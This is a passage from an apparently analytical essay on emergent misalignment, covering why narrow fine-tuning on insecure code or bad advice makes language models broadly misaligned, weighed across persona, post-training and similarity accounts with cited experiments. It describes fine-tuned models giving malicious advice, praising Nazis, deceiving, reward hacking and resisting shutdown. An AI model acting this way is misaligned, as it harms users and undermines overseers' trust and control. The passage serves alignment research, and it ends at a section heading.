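The natural answer is that the fine-tuning data reinforces those habits, since the assistant in every insecure-code example answers promptly, stays on the subject and supplies code. In terms of the toy network, the habits have their own weights, which changing $v$ does not affect. The politeness control suggests the same separation in reverse, since training a reward model on a harmless habit left its preference between sound and harmful advice mostly unchanged.

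But examples of code neither show nor contradict many of an assistant's habits, such as how it lays out a recipe or ends a conversation. If the model had learned a single tendency to do whatever wins in preference training, those habits should have weakened along with its honesty. Mowshowitz has only an impression that they survive, and someone should measure it. A cleaner test, which Mowshowitz also proposed, is to forbid an innocent word throughout post-training and see whether fine-tuning on insecure code brings it back.

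If the impression is right, narrow fine-tuning reverses a specifically moral tendency. The preference label cannot have made that tendency moral, because the label is the same whether an answer won for being kind or for being well laid out. The model must tell the two apart by the content of the answers, as it already understood that content when preference training began. Post-training would then be working with moral categories the model already had. It could still affect which of those categories share a direction and how strongly they are tied to it, which is all the shaping claim requires.

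## The case that pretraining already ties them together

If preference training works with moral categories that a model already has, those categories must come from text. In novels, a man who swindles his business partner usually lies to his wife. News reports about fraudsters mention threats and forged papers, and forum users who post malicious code are often rude to newcomers. Learning these patterns lowers a model's pretraining loss, because the next words depend a good deal on what sort of person is writing. On the pretraining view, the model learns which faults occur together in people and stories before anyone gives it guidelines. Narrow fine-tuning on one fault then makes it write like a character who has that fault and the others that usually accompany it.

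### Selecting a character

The fullest statement of this view is *The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026). They give a base model the start of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the model's continuation, David puts his own ambitions first and writes a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what he is prepared to do to get it. Marks and colleagues call the characters a model can simulate in this way personas. In their account, the polite assistant is another persona, and the model writes its lines as if continuing a script.

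According to the persona selection model, pretraining gives a language model a probability distribution over personas. Each later training example is evidence about the assistant, and it shifts probability towards personas that would have given that answer and away from those that would not. The result is still a distribution, so one model can sound like different people in different conversations. Marks and colleagues credit earlier writers with the idea and leave open how much of a model's behaviour it explains.

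Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is probably not a competent and ethical assistant. Marks and colleagues list three likelier types: a malicious person, a saboteur and someone who is generally sarcastic. All three would also give alarming answers to a bored user. In their best example, which has nothing to do with morality, a model trained to use archaic bird names went on to claim that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century. No guideline connects birds with the number of states, so this link can only have come from pretraining text. This shows that narrow fine-tuning can bring out a whole character without relying on moral training, though it doesn't prove that text also supplied the links between harms.

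### The selection as arithmetic

Bayes' rule shows how quickly a few examples could change the character. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose the assistant is one of three characters $c$, with these probabilities before fine-tuning: careful 0.98, careless 0.015 and malicious 0.005. Asked for ordinary code, they supply insecure code without saying so with probabilities 0.01, 0.2 and 0.6. After one such example $y$, the probability of each character is

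$$P(c\mid y)=\frac{P(y\mid c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'}P(y\mid c')\,P(c')} ,$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability before the example, $P(y\mid c)$ is the chance that character $c$ would produce it, and the sum runs over all three characters. For the malicious one, the top line is 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.003. The bottom line is 0.0098 + 0.003 + 0.003 = 0.0158, and the result is 0.19.

| Character | Before | After one example | After two |
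|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Careless | 0.015 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Malicious | 0.005 | 0.19 | 0.72 |

After the first example, the careless and malicious characters are equally likely, because the careless one starts out three times as likely but is a third as likely to write the code. The second example favours the malicious character. If that character would recommend a hitman half the time and the others never would, the two examples raise the chance of that recommendation from 0.25% to 36%, although neither mentions violence.

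The same rule explains why insecure code requested for teaching has no such effect. When a user asks for insecure code to show to a security class, all three characters are likely to supply it, say with probability 0.9 each. That factor appears in every term of the formula and cancels, so the same code no longer gives any evidence about which character wrote it, and the probability of the malicious character stays at 0.005 however many examples the model sees.

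The illustration also suggests that a long run of mixed good and bad examples should favour the character whose own habits best match the mixture. With these numbers, that is the careful character if less than about 7% of the code is insecure, the careless one between 7% and 39%, and the malicious one above that. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on such mixtures, always using 6,000 examples in total. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was subtly wrong, but only when three quarters of the code was insecure. So there is a threshold, as the arithmetic suggests, but where it lies depends on the kind of fault.

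Bayes' rule gives the right direction, but real training clearly doesn't change the model by the amounts the arithmetic implies. Under exact updating, the malicious character would be practically certain after 6,000 examples of insecure code, yet the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time. It would then take about 27,000 examples of secure code to make the careful character as likely as the malicious one, whereas 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment in GPT-4o.

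A result in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) goes against the teaching explanation. Nadaf fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on both versions of the code data. The models trained on undisclosed insecure code gave misaligned answers between 1.8% and 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version between 4.5% and 8.0%. The direction of the first training step, a more sensitive measurement, did separate the two versions in the expected way. Perhaps the difference in intent affects a model of this size too weakly to show in its answers.

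### Turning against norms in general

Mowshowitz agrees that the links come from text but doubts that the model selects any particular character. On his account, it becomes "antinormative", meaning it does whatever seems superficially worst. He points out that the bad answers serve no plan. A villain with a goal would hide it, but the insecure-code model expresses admiration for Nazis when asked about dinner guests. People sometimes behave like this too. Groups embrace cruelty or absurd beliefs to prove their loyalty, and some people side with transgressors because they are transgressing.

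The writer Ben Hoffman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, explains how a model might learn this. Honest mistakes in code and in conduct have many unrelated causes, but a wish to mess things up can produce both bad code and bad conduct. Hoffman adds that "we use the same words of approval and disapproval" for code as for behaviour. A model that has to compress a huge amount of text would do so more efficiently if it represented bad code and bad conduct partly by the same means. Writing insecure code for a class breaks no norm, so under this variant too, training on such code should do little harm.

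It is hard to tell from a model's answers which version is right. A character in a novel can be a crooked mechanic without also wanting machines to enslave humanity. Answers that combine medical fraud, contempt for women and claims that AI is superior therefore look more like the work of several villains than of one, which favours Mowshowitz. But Marks and colleagues allow for a distribution over personas, which can include several villains. The difference between the versions matters more for unfamiliar guidelines, because a model could turn against a norm that no character in its pretraining text ever broke.

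### Features that respond to villains and satirists

Wang and colleagues looked for the characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Theirs had 2.1 million directions, called latents or features, of which only 64 could be active at any token. They trained it on the activity of the GPT-4o base model as it processed pretraining text, because they hypothesised that the representations that matter for generalisation form during pretraining.

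They then ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and ranked the features by how much their activity increased. They added each of the top 1,000 to the original model's activations in turn, a technique known as steering, and checked whether its answers became misaligned. The rest of the study examined the ten features that had the strongest effect at steering strengths that left the model coherent.

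To find out what these features represented, the researchers searched web text for the passages that activated them most. The strongest feature, which they call the toxic persona feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) prints some of these passages. In one, two German airmen laugh about firing on a crowd in an English market square. In another, a schemer in Harry Potter fan fiction plots to trap the hero into marriage. Several other features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice and satirical lists of what not to do. An assistant that tells people never to see a doctor could plausibly be drawing on text like this.

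Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it almost eliminated misalignment in models fine-tuned on insecure code, but had less effect on models fine-tuned on bad legal advice. The feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the study's main comparison from every aligned one, and it rose even when only 5% of the training data was bad, which was too little to produce any misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies such personas because this makes the bad answers in the training data more probable. The many other behaviours associated with those personas then become more probable too. Fine-tuning produced the same broad misalignment in a helpful-only GPT-4o, so refusal training does not create the effect.

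The features also produce different faults. The toxic persona feature increases illegal recommendations but not factual errors. One of the satire features does increase factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activate the satire features more and give more absurd answers. We would expect roughly this pattern if each dataset drew on a slightly different set of personas.

Human-written data fits the persona view less well. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on real functions with security holes, taken from public code, the toxic persona feature hardly activated. The persona view can explain this, because most real security holes are honest mistakes and so are evidence of carelessness rather than malice. That explanation doesn't work for *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), in which Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues used text about villains.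 They found similar features in four open models. Adding the strongest one to Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter Google model, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features. The highest-ranked documents were descriptions of villains on fan sites, stories of domination and submission, and scornful opinion posts.

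When Vetter and colleagues cleaned up these documents and fine-tuned models on them as answers to prompts, at most 4.6% of the models' answers were misaligned, and 32% of the answers in that case were incoherent. The effect was clearer when they fine-tuned on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini generated from the same documents. Misalignment in Gemma 3 then reached 10.4%, with little incoherence, compared with 4.0% for pairs generated from random documents under the same settings. The subject matter evidently contributes, but only takes effect when the text has the form of an assistant's reply or something of the style of machine-written text. A fan site describes a villain as someone other than the assistant, and Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona formed in pretraining to the assistant's role.

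### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit the data by giving bad advice only on medical questions and behaving normally otherwise. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked why such models also misbehave outside medicine.

They first had to show that a model can learn the narrow rule. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. The model either became broadly misaligned or hardly learned to give bad medical advice. So they added a penalty to the training loss that grew as the model's predictions on other subjects moved away from the original model's. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. They could then make three comparisons between this narrow solution and the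 general one, which gives bad answers on every subject.

Soligo and colleagues first compared the efficiency of the general and narrow solutions. Fine-tuning adds a set of numbers to the model's parameters, and the overall size of that change is its norm. They scaled each learned change up and down and measured the loss on the medical data at every size. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change. This seems odd, since the data contained only medical questions and the narrow model was trained specifically for those. One possible reason is that the narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others. A question about protein powder might count as medicine or as sport, and that ambiguity keeps the narrow model from putting full probability on the bad answer. A model that always gives bad advice doesn't have to make the distinction.

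They tested stability by disturbing each solution. If $x$ is the learned change and $y$ is random noise at right angles to it, the disturbed version is

$$x'=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x+\varepsilon y ,$$

where $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of noise. The square root keeps the overall size constant if $x$ and $y$ are equally long. As $\varepsilon$ grew, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution. The narrow solution also didn't last. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training on the same medical data, the model drifted back to general misalignment.

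In the last comparison, Soligo and colleagues applied changes of equal size to the model and measured how much each altered its predictions on pretraining text. The general solution altered them more than the narrow one. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, as published in 2026, calls it "more influential in the pre-training distribution". This makes sense if the model constantly uses general badness to predict text such as dialogue, crime reports and angry reviews, while "bad advice, but only about medicine" is a distinction that has rarely helped with prediction. Fine-tuning would then learn the general solution because pretraining has already built it.

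Only the third result points to pretraining, and even that came from a model that had already been through post-training. The efficiency and stability results would look the same if post-training had built the route, as it does in the toy network, where changing the shared weights $v$ is the most efficient way to reverse a fault. Soligo and colleagues say that they ran no pretraining experiments and did not check whether their measures predict how a new dataset will generalise. They also found that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets converge on nearly the same internal direction, although *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a case in which that direction fails to transfer.

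### Inherited, strengthened or regrouped

A feature that responds to villains in web text was clearly available before post-training, but this doesn't show that villainy and bad car advice were already linked. Post-training might have given the feature more influence over the assistant's answers, or connected it to behaviour it had not affected before. Wang and colleagues' method could easily miss such changes. They built their dictionary from the base model, so every feature in it comes from pretraining, and they ran their steering experiments on GPT-4o after post-training. Marks and colleagues concede a related bias. Features that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that form later, in which case researchers will mostly find the ones from pretraining.

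OpenAI notes in a footnote that the toxic persona feature in the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o is most active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play an abnormal character. Post-training may have changed the feature's role, or chat logs may just contain more jailbreaks than web pages do. A direct test would add the feature to the base model, record which faults become more common, and repeat this after each stage of training. If the same faults become more common every time, the grouping is inherited from pretraining.

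Nadaf's main experiment comes close to such a test, but it starts from a model that had already been through instruction training. Nadaf had the model read identical answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as cautious, and recorded the difference in internal activity. In four unrelated fields, the differences lay in much the same small set of directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions did nothing. Adding them to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The directions therefore existed before the narrow fine-tuning and affect whether the model gives misaligned answers. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may have blocked bad characters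 altogether rather than the spread from one fault to others. Because of the earlier instruction training, Nadaf also leaves open where the directions came from.

Some evidence does come from pretrained models. Marks and colleagues cite work that found a direction in models' activity marking how assistant-like a character is. The same direction exists in the models' pretrained versions, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activity as it read each test question, before any narrow fine-tuning, and used the recordings to predict how aligned its answer would be after that fine-tuning. This worked for the pretrained version as well as for the assistant. If post-training had thoroughly regrouped the model's faults, recordings from the pretrained version should have been of little use.

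The best evidence would come from changing the pretraining text. Askin and colleagues did this in a small artificial world where a model could carry out each task in two ways, one of which stood for misbehaviour. They varied the share of misbehaviour in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, trained the model to behave well, and then trained it to misbehave on one task. For an easy task, the pretraining mix made little difference to how far the misbehaviour spread. For a hard task, the spread relative to the effect on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. Pretraining can therefore influence how far misbehaviour spreads, at least in a small artificial world and for some tasks.

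The results of two experiments with real text seem to conflict. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on reward hacking, or cheating on a task to get a high score. Their models became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat, but the effect disappeared when pretraining-style documents cut the conceptual link between such cheating and bad behaviour. The extra stories about well-behaved AI in *Alignment Pretraining* gave no protection against training on bad advice.

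The Bayesian example suggests how both can be true. Stories about good machines change the starting probabilities, which evidence quickly overwhelms. If the malicious character starts at 0.0005 instead of 0.005, it takes four examples rather than two for its probability to pass 0.7, a negligible difference in a dataset of thousands. Documents that make cheating look innocent change the chance that a good character would cheat. If a careful assistant is as likely to cheat as a malicious one, no number of examples of cheating can tell them apart. On this reading, the null result in *Alignment Pretraining* is much weaker evidence against the persona view than it first appears.

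Fine-tuning may also do something other than select a character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that ordinary training to play a character barely changed what models internally represent as true, whereas emergent misalignment changed it broadly, well beyond the field of the training data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers the possibility that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. It proposes training on harmful data while preserving that ability, to see whether the assistant still moves towards harmful types of character. However, *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that training a model into a bad character leaves its general capabilities intact, so any damage would have to be limited to how the model handles characters.

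### Familiar and unfamiliar guidelines

The persona view implies a formula for the entries of the transfer matrix. After training on fault $j$, the chance of fault $k$ is

$$P(k\mid D_j)=\sum_c P(k\mid c)\,P(c\mid D_j),$$

where $D_j$ is the training data showing fault $j$, $P(c\mid D_j)$ is the probability of character $c$ after that training, and $P(k\mid c)$ is how often that character commits fault $k$. Text settles what each character does. Guidelines can change how likely each character is at the start, but they can't easily make swindlers kind to their parents.

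So even under guidelines that treat insolence to a parent as seriously as assault, training on bad car advice should make a model insolent only to the extent that dishonest people in its pretraining text are insolent. On the strict version of the view, the pattern of misbehaviour hardly depends on the guidelines.

A looser version allows some difference when the guidelines describe a familiar character. Stories about the pious contain hypocrites, and stories about loyal soldiers contain traitors and fanatics. Post-training that makes the assistant resemble a soldier could also raise the probability of the types that appear alongside soldiers in stories, so training in a fault might make this model act like a traitor and another model act like a swindler. The four constitutions that Del Pinal and colleagues compared might differ in this way. The pattern should still be predictable from text.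 A researcher could have the base model continue stories in which such a character commits the trained fault, and count which other faults appear.

A scrambled list of guidelines that matches no character might forbid cruelty, mentioning the moon and rounding numbers, but permit theft. If pretraining already ties misbehaviours together, a model should learn the moon and rounding rules as isolated habits. Training it to be cruel should then make it more willing to steal, because cruel people in stories often steal, but no more likely to mention the moon or round numbers. If post-training ties them together instead, the same training should make the model mention the moon and round numbers again, and have no effect on theft.

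Mowshowitz's variant weakens this contrast. A model that turns against norms in general could also break the moon rule, if post-training had taught it to treat the rule as a norm. A model that adopts the familiar character of a rebel could break it too. Talk of the moon after cruelty training would therefore not refute the pretraining view by itself. The result for theft would be more informative. The list allows theft, but almost everything else condemns it, so a rise in theft would have to come from pretraining text.

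Developers can also try to add a new character to the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues note that an ideal assistant has traits that few fictional characters have, such as comfort with being switched off or with having no lasting memory. They recommend adding stories about such an assistant, and describe Claude's constitution as partly an attempt to "materialize a new archetype". If those stories cover only the assistant's virtues, then on the persona view its failings will probably come from the nearest familiar character. For a machine trained to resist being switched off, that could well be HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

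## The case that there is no single cluster

The post-training and pretraining views disagree about what links insecure code to praise for Nazis, but both assume that there is a link to explain. On a third view, a model that learns to give bad answers to one set of prompts will also give worse answers to prompts that it represents in a similar way, and the effect will weaken as the similarity decreases. The "cluster" would then just be the bad answers to prompts similar to those in the researchers' dataset, and a different dataset could produce a different cluster. Neither guidelines nor novels would need to have linked any particular set of faults.

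### Distance from the training data

The best evidence for this view comes from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, published in August 2026. The researchers took chatbots that had already been through post-training and ran them on 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They chose prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. For each prompt $p$ they recorded the model's internal activity at the last token, $h_p$, and measured

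$$d(p)=1-\cos(h_p,\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average activity over the prompts in a harmful dataset, and $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the two. The distance is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The researchers also fine-tuned each model on the harmful dataset and had GPT-5.4 rate its answers for evil on a scale from 0 to 100.

After fine-tuning, the models gave less evil answers to prompts that were further from the training data. The Spearman correlation between distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This measure compares two rank orders and runs from −1 to 1. It was only −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the distant prompts weren't just harder to answer badly. The distances come from the original model, so a researcher could have predicted roughly which prompts would get evil answers before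 doing any harmful training.

The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best result. Zhang and colleagues, who predicted scores for individual questions, could explain 20% to 50% of the variation from the model's activity before fine-tuning. They also point out that the original model can't fully determine the scores, because they found that harmful datasets don't all produce nearly the same scores on the same questions.

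Distance also hardly tracked some large effects in *Not Magical*, where adding a few random tokens to the end of a question made the evil rating vary by 50 to 75 points between versions. A transfer matrix filled in from one wording per fault will therefore be unreliable.

A more basic limitation is that distance predicts how evil an answer will be, but not what kind of evil. The researchers nevertheless see their result as a rebuttal of the persona view. They compared fine-tuned models with models instructed to be evil, and found that the correlation with distance averaged only −0.08 in the instructed models. But it was +0.69 in Gemma 3 and −0.66 in Olmo 3.1, and the Olmo correlation was as strong as in the fine-tuned version. The persona view also lets a model's character vary between conversations, so an evil persona that appears mainly in conversations resembling the training data would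 fit both accounts.

Distance could still mislead a comparison of guidelines. Suppose two models learn different guidelines, then both train on bad car advice, and only one becomes insolent to parents. That model's post-training may have included many family questions written in the style of car questions, which brought the two topics closer together. The difference in behaviour would then come from post-training, but not from ranking insolence alongside assault. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure the distances in both models before training them on the car advice.

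### Why some studies find a shared direction

Soligo and colleagues found nearly the same internal direction in models trained on different bad datasets, which is hard to reconcile with separate clusters. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) add evidence from attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked 368 heads in each copy by how far each one pushed the model towards misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five in all three copies.

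They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output. The share of misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy, from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy. Replacing random heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between copies. This is good evidence of a shared mechanism, though the test used only nine prompts.

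But all three datasets consist of people asking for advice and getting bad advice, as do the datasets behind Soligo and colleagues' main comparison and the shared bad-advice weights that Orgad and colleagues found. *Not Magical* compares directions across a wider range of data, including a set of odd aesthetic tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. It also includes versions of some datasets rewritten as code with the same content. The table gives the average cosine between directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

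| Model | Datasets compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

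Training a model on bad medical advice has more in common with training it on a taste for bad recorder music than with training it on the same medical advice written as code. Format also affects how much misbehaviour spreads. The code version of a dataset led to a rate of misaligned answers that was 52.5% lower on average than the conversational version.

They then removed the insecure-code direction from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.48% to 15.28%, though it should have fallen if the two faults shared a mechanism. Removing the model's own medical direction instead lowered the rate to 1.30%. A test with random directions would show whether the rise was specific to the insecure-code direction or came from general damage to the model.

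Differences in data therefore explain most of the conflict, since studies that use only advice find a shared direction and studies that add code don't. Training methods also affect the results. Many of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a number called its rank. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tried ranks from 2 to 512 and found the most misalignment at around 50. Cundy suggests that a model with little room to change may have to become generally bad to write bad code. But limited room to change can't explain why the studies of directions disagree, because *Not Magical* trained all the weights and still found a cosine of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice.

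An experiment that used only advice would probably find one cluster whatever the guidelines were, while an experiment that mixed advice with code might find two. Each kind of wrongdoing would need to appear in the same mix of formats. Otherwise, the blocks in the transfer matrix could reflect differences in format rather than in the kind of wrongdoing.

### Swearing and other separate patterns

If there are several clusters, they should differ in behaviour as well as in geometry. The clearest example is a model trained on profane answers, described in *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, which a researcher named Hunter posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025. Hunter took a model's answers about Wikipedia topics and had another model add profanity without changing the facts. After removing rewrites that were wrong or hostile to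 the reader, Hunter fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the remaining 2,000 or so.

The resulting model was rude and somewhat selfish, but mostly harmless. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it proposed a global minimum wage and heavy redistribution of wealth. When offered one wish, it asked for the FBI's file on The Doors. Some answers were nastier, including one in which it asked for help tracking down a woman who had left. Hunter read the 75 answers that an automated judge had rated worst and found only 10 clearly malicious. The judge had given the lowest possible score to an answer in which the model swore at a bored user while offering to help, even though the judge's instructions permitted swearing.

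The mostly harmless result counts against a single tendency to avoid everything that post-training forbids, because developers train assistants to avoid both swearing and recommending murder. The persona view explains this result better, because people who swear a lot are often rude but seldom murderous. Hunter also draws this conclusion. So more than one cluster isn't necessarily a problem for the pretraining view, which can explain each one as a different character.

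The judge's bias is a bigger problem for an experiment on guidelines than it was for Hunter. The judge is a chatbot, and its developers trained it to rate certain things as bad. If it scores a model whose guidelines permit swearing but forbid insolence to parents, it will probably count the swearing as misbehaviour and miss the insolence. The familiar cluster would then appear in the results partly because of the judge's training.

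In a later draft, Hunter compared directions in six fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B from three groups of researchers. The directions fell into three pairs, with a cosine of 0.85 between those of two models trained on bad medical advice by different groups, 0.75 between those for financial and sports advice, and 0.41 between those for profanity and malicious data. The angle between the average direction of the medical pair and that of the profanity and malicious data pair was 100.2°.

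Hunter concludes that these are independent mechanisms, but the evidence is mixed. Elsewhere in the draft, Hunter describes a shared component that accounts for 60% to 80% of the similarity. With one exception, each direction comes from a single training run, and Hunter trained both models in the profanity pair, so differences between laboratories may explain some of the separation. Hunter also took each direction from the layer where it worked best, and those layers varied. This might be why the medical and financial directions look unrelated here but similar in Olmo.

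The steering results also count against full independence. Adding Hunter's profanity and malicious directions to the advice-trained models was 57% to 64% effective at making them misbehave, while adding the advice-trained models' directions to Hunter's models was only 12% to 15% effective. If the mechanisms were fully separate, neither should have worked. Two directions can be at right angles in one layer and still affect the same behaviour later in the model, so geometry alone can't establish how many clusters there are.

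### Measuring eight behaviours separately

Most studies report only the share of answers that a judge calls misaligned, which can't show whether two models went wrong in the same way. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues introduced a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately, using 3,202 test items. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets and left out test items on the same subject as the training data.

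Some faults are common even before fine-tuning, so they scored each behaviour $b$ by how much of the remaining room it used up:

$$\Delta_b=\frac{r_b(M')-r_b(M)}{1-r_b(M)},$$

where $r_b(M)$ is the rate of the behaviour in the original model and $r_b(M')$ the rate after fine-tuning. A rise from 0% to 20% scores 0.2, and so does a rise from 50% to 60%. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. The remaining control, secure code, matched only the subject and format.

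| Behaviour | Average score after harmful data | After control data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.042 | −0.021 |

All eight faults rose after harmful training and almost none rose after the controls, which is evidence for a broad cluster, although one model became noticeably worse after training on secure code. The models varied widely: Ministral 3 14B averaged 0.565 over the behaviours, while Qwen3.8 27B barely changed, at 0.001, perhaps because LoRA had less to change in its unusual architecture.

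The pattern also varied a good deal between fine-tuned models that scored the same on the usual measure, the eight questions from Betley and colleagues. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates on those questions. In the typical pair, the behaviour on which the two models differed most was 0.28 apart, four times what chance variation in the test items would produce. Training on insecure code and training on wrong answers in mathematics both gave an average rate of zero on the eight questions, yet the first raised discrimination by 0.18 and the second raised deception by 0.31. A researcher who compared two sets of guidelines by that rate alone could easily miss a real difference in the pattern.

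Domingues and colleagues also estimated how many separate patterns the eight behaviours contain. If $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along the $i$-th independent pattern, the effective number is

$$D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

which is 1 if one pattern accounts for everything and 8 if eight patterns have equal shares. They found 1.63. One pattern, in which all eight behaviours rise together, accounted for 77.5% of the variation. Most of the rest involved deception and weapons of mass destruction.

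The 1.63 is weaker evidence for a single cluster than it looks, because it was calculated after subtracting each dataset's average scores. Those averages are the rows of a transfer matrix, so the calculation can't show whether training on different faults has different effects. Suppose bad medical advice raises deception by 0.5 and discrimination by 0.1 on average, and bad financial advice does the reverse. If each of these numbers is 0.1 higher in a susceptible model and 0.1 lower in a resistant one, the calculation finds a single pattern, although the two datasets have different effects. The 1.63 is still good evidence that models more susceptible than others to one fault are usually more susceptible to the rest.

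### An effect that is easy to miss

Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports results from two random seeds, the numbers that set the chance elements of training. The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models separately on insecure and secure code, had them complete 240 neutral sentences, and counted a model as misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, met this criterion with both seeds. Three more met it with only one seed.

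Misalignment also appeared late, after the affected models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task. If two models with different guidelines train for the same number of steps, one may have reached that point and the other not. Their matrices would then differ because of timing, and the difference might disappear with a few more steps.

Insecure code had the least effect on small models, which are the ones a laboratory could afford to post-train many times. These models would probably produce an almost empty matrix under every set of guidelines, which could be mistaken for proof that guidelines don't matter. Training on reckless medical advice seems to solve this problem, as it made all 12 models significantly misaligned. But misalignment then appeared after only about 39% of the task. The researchers think this is because medical advice is so close in meaning to test questions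 about harm and safety, so it may cause misalignment more reliably because the models have less to generalize.

The study also tested whether the models trained on insecure code became less truthful on a standard set of questions. Fifteen combinations of model and seed showed broad misalignment, a loss of truthfulness, or both, but only five of them showed both. This suggests that the two faults are partly separate. However, a model that just misses the threshold on one test counts as unaffected on that test, so the true overlap is probably larger than a third.

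Models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, with a correlation of −0.60. The researchers warn that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. Still, guidelines that produce a better-behaved starting model might appear to link harms more closely simply because that model has more room to get worse.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. They reproduced the original misalignment. Forty sound examples seemed to remove it, and the second round of risky advice hardly brought it back. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

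Rao and colleagues also looked for the abrupt change in the add-on's weights that earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. They saw one at about step 200, but it didn't coincide with any change in behaviour. They conclude that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust emergent misalignment is. However, they used only one model, and their own results show that the misalignment is real and that the supposed immunity was an artefact.

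Different guidelines will almost inevitably produce answers of different lengths. A model trained to explain its refusals will write longer ones than a model trained to obey authority and say no more. If researchers then train both models on the same short, bad answers, the first model's style has to change much more. That alone could make misbehaviour spread further in one model, so researchers would need to match answer lengths in both rounds of training.

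## Does misbehaviour spread in models that had no post-training?

The most direct test of the necessity claim is to fine-tune a base model on one fault. Such a model has been trained on text about many crimes but has had no preference training to link them. If other faults appear too, at least some of the links existed before post-training; if none do, the links probably come from post-training. Betley and colleagues ran this test in their *Nature* paper.

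### The base-model experiment

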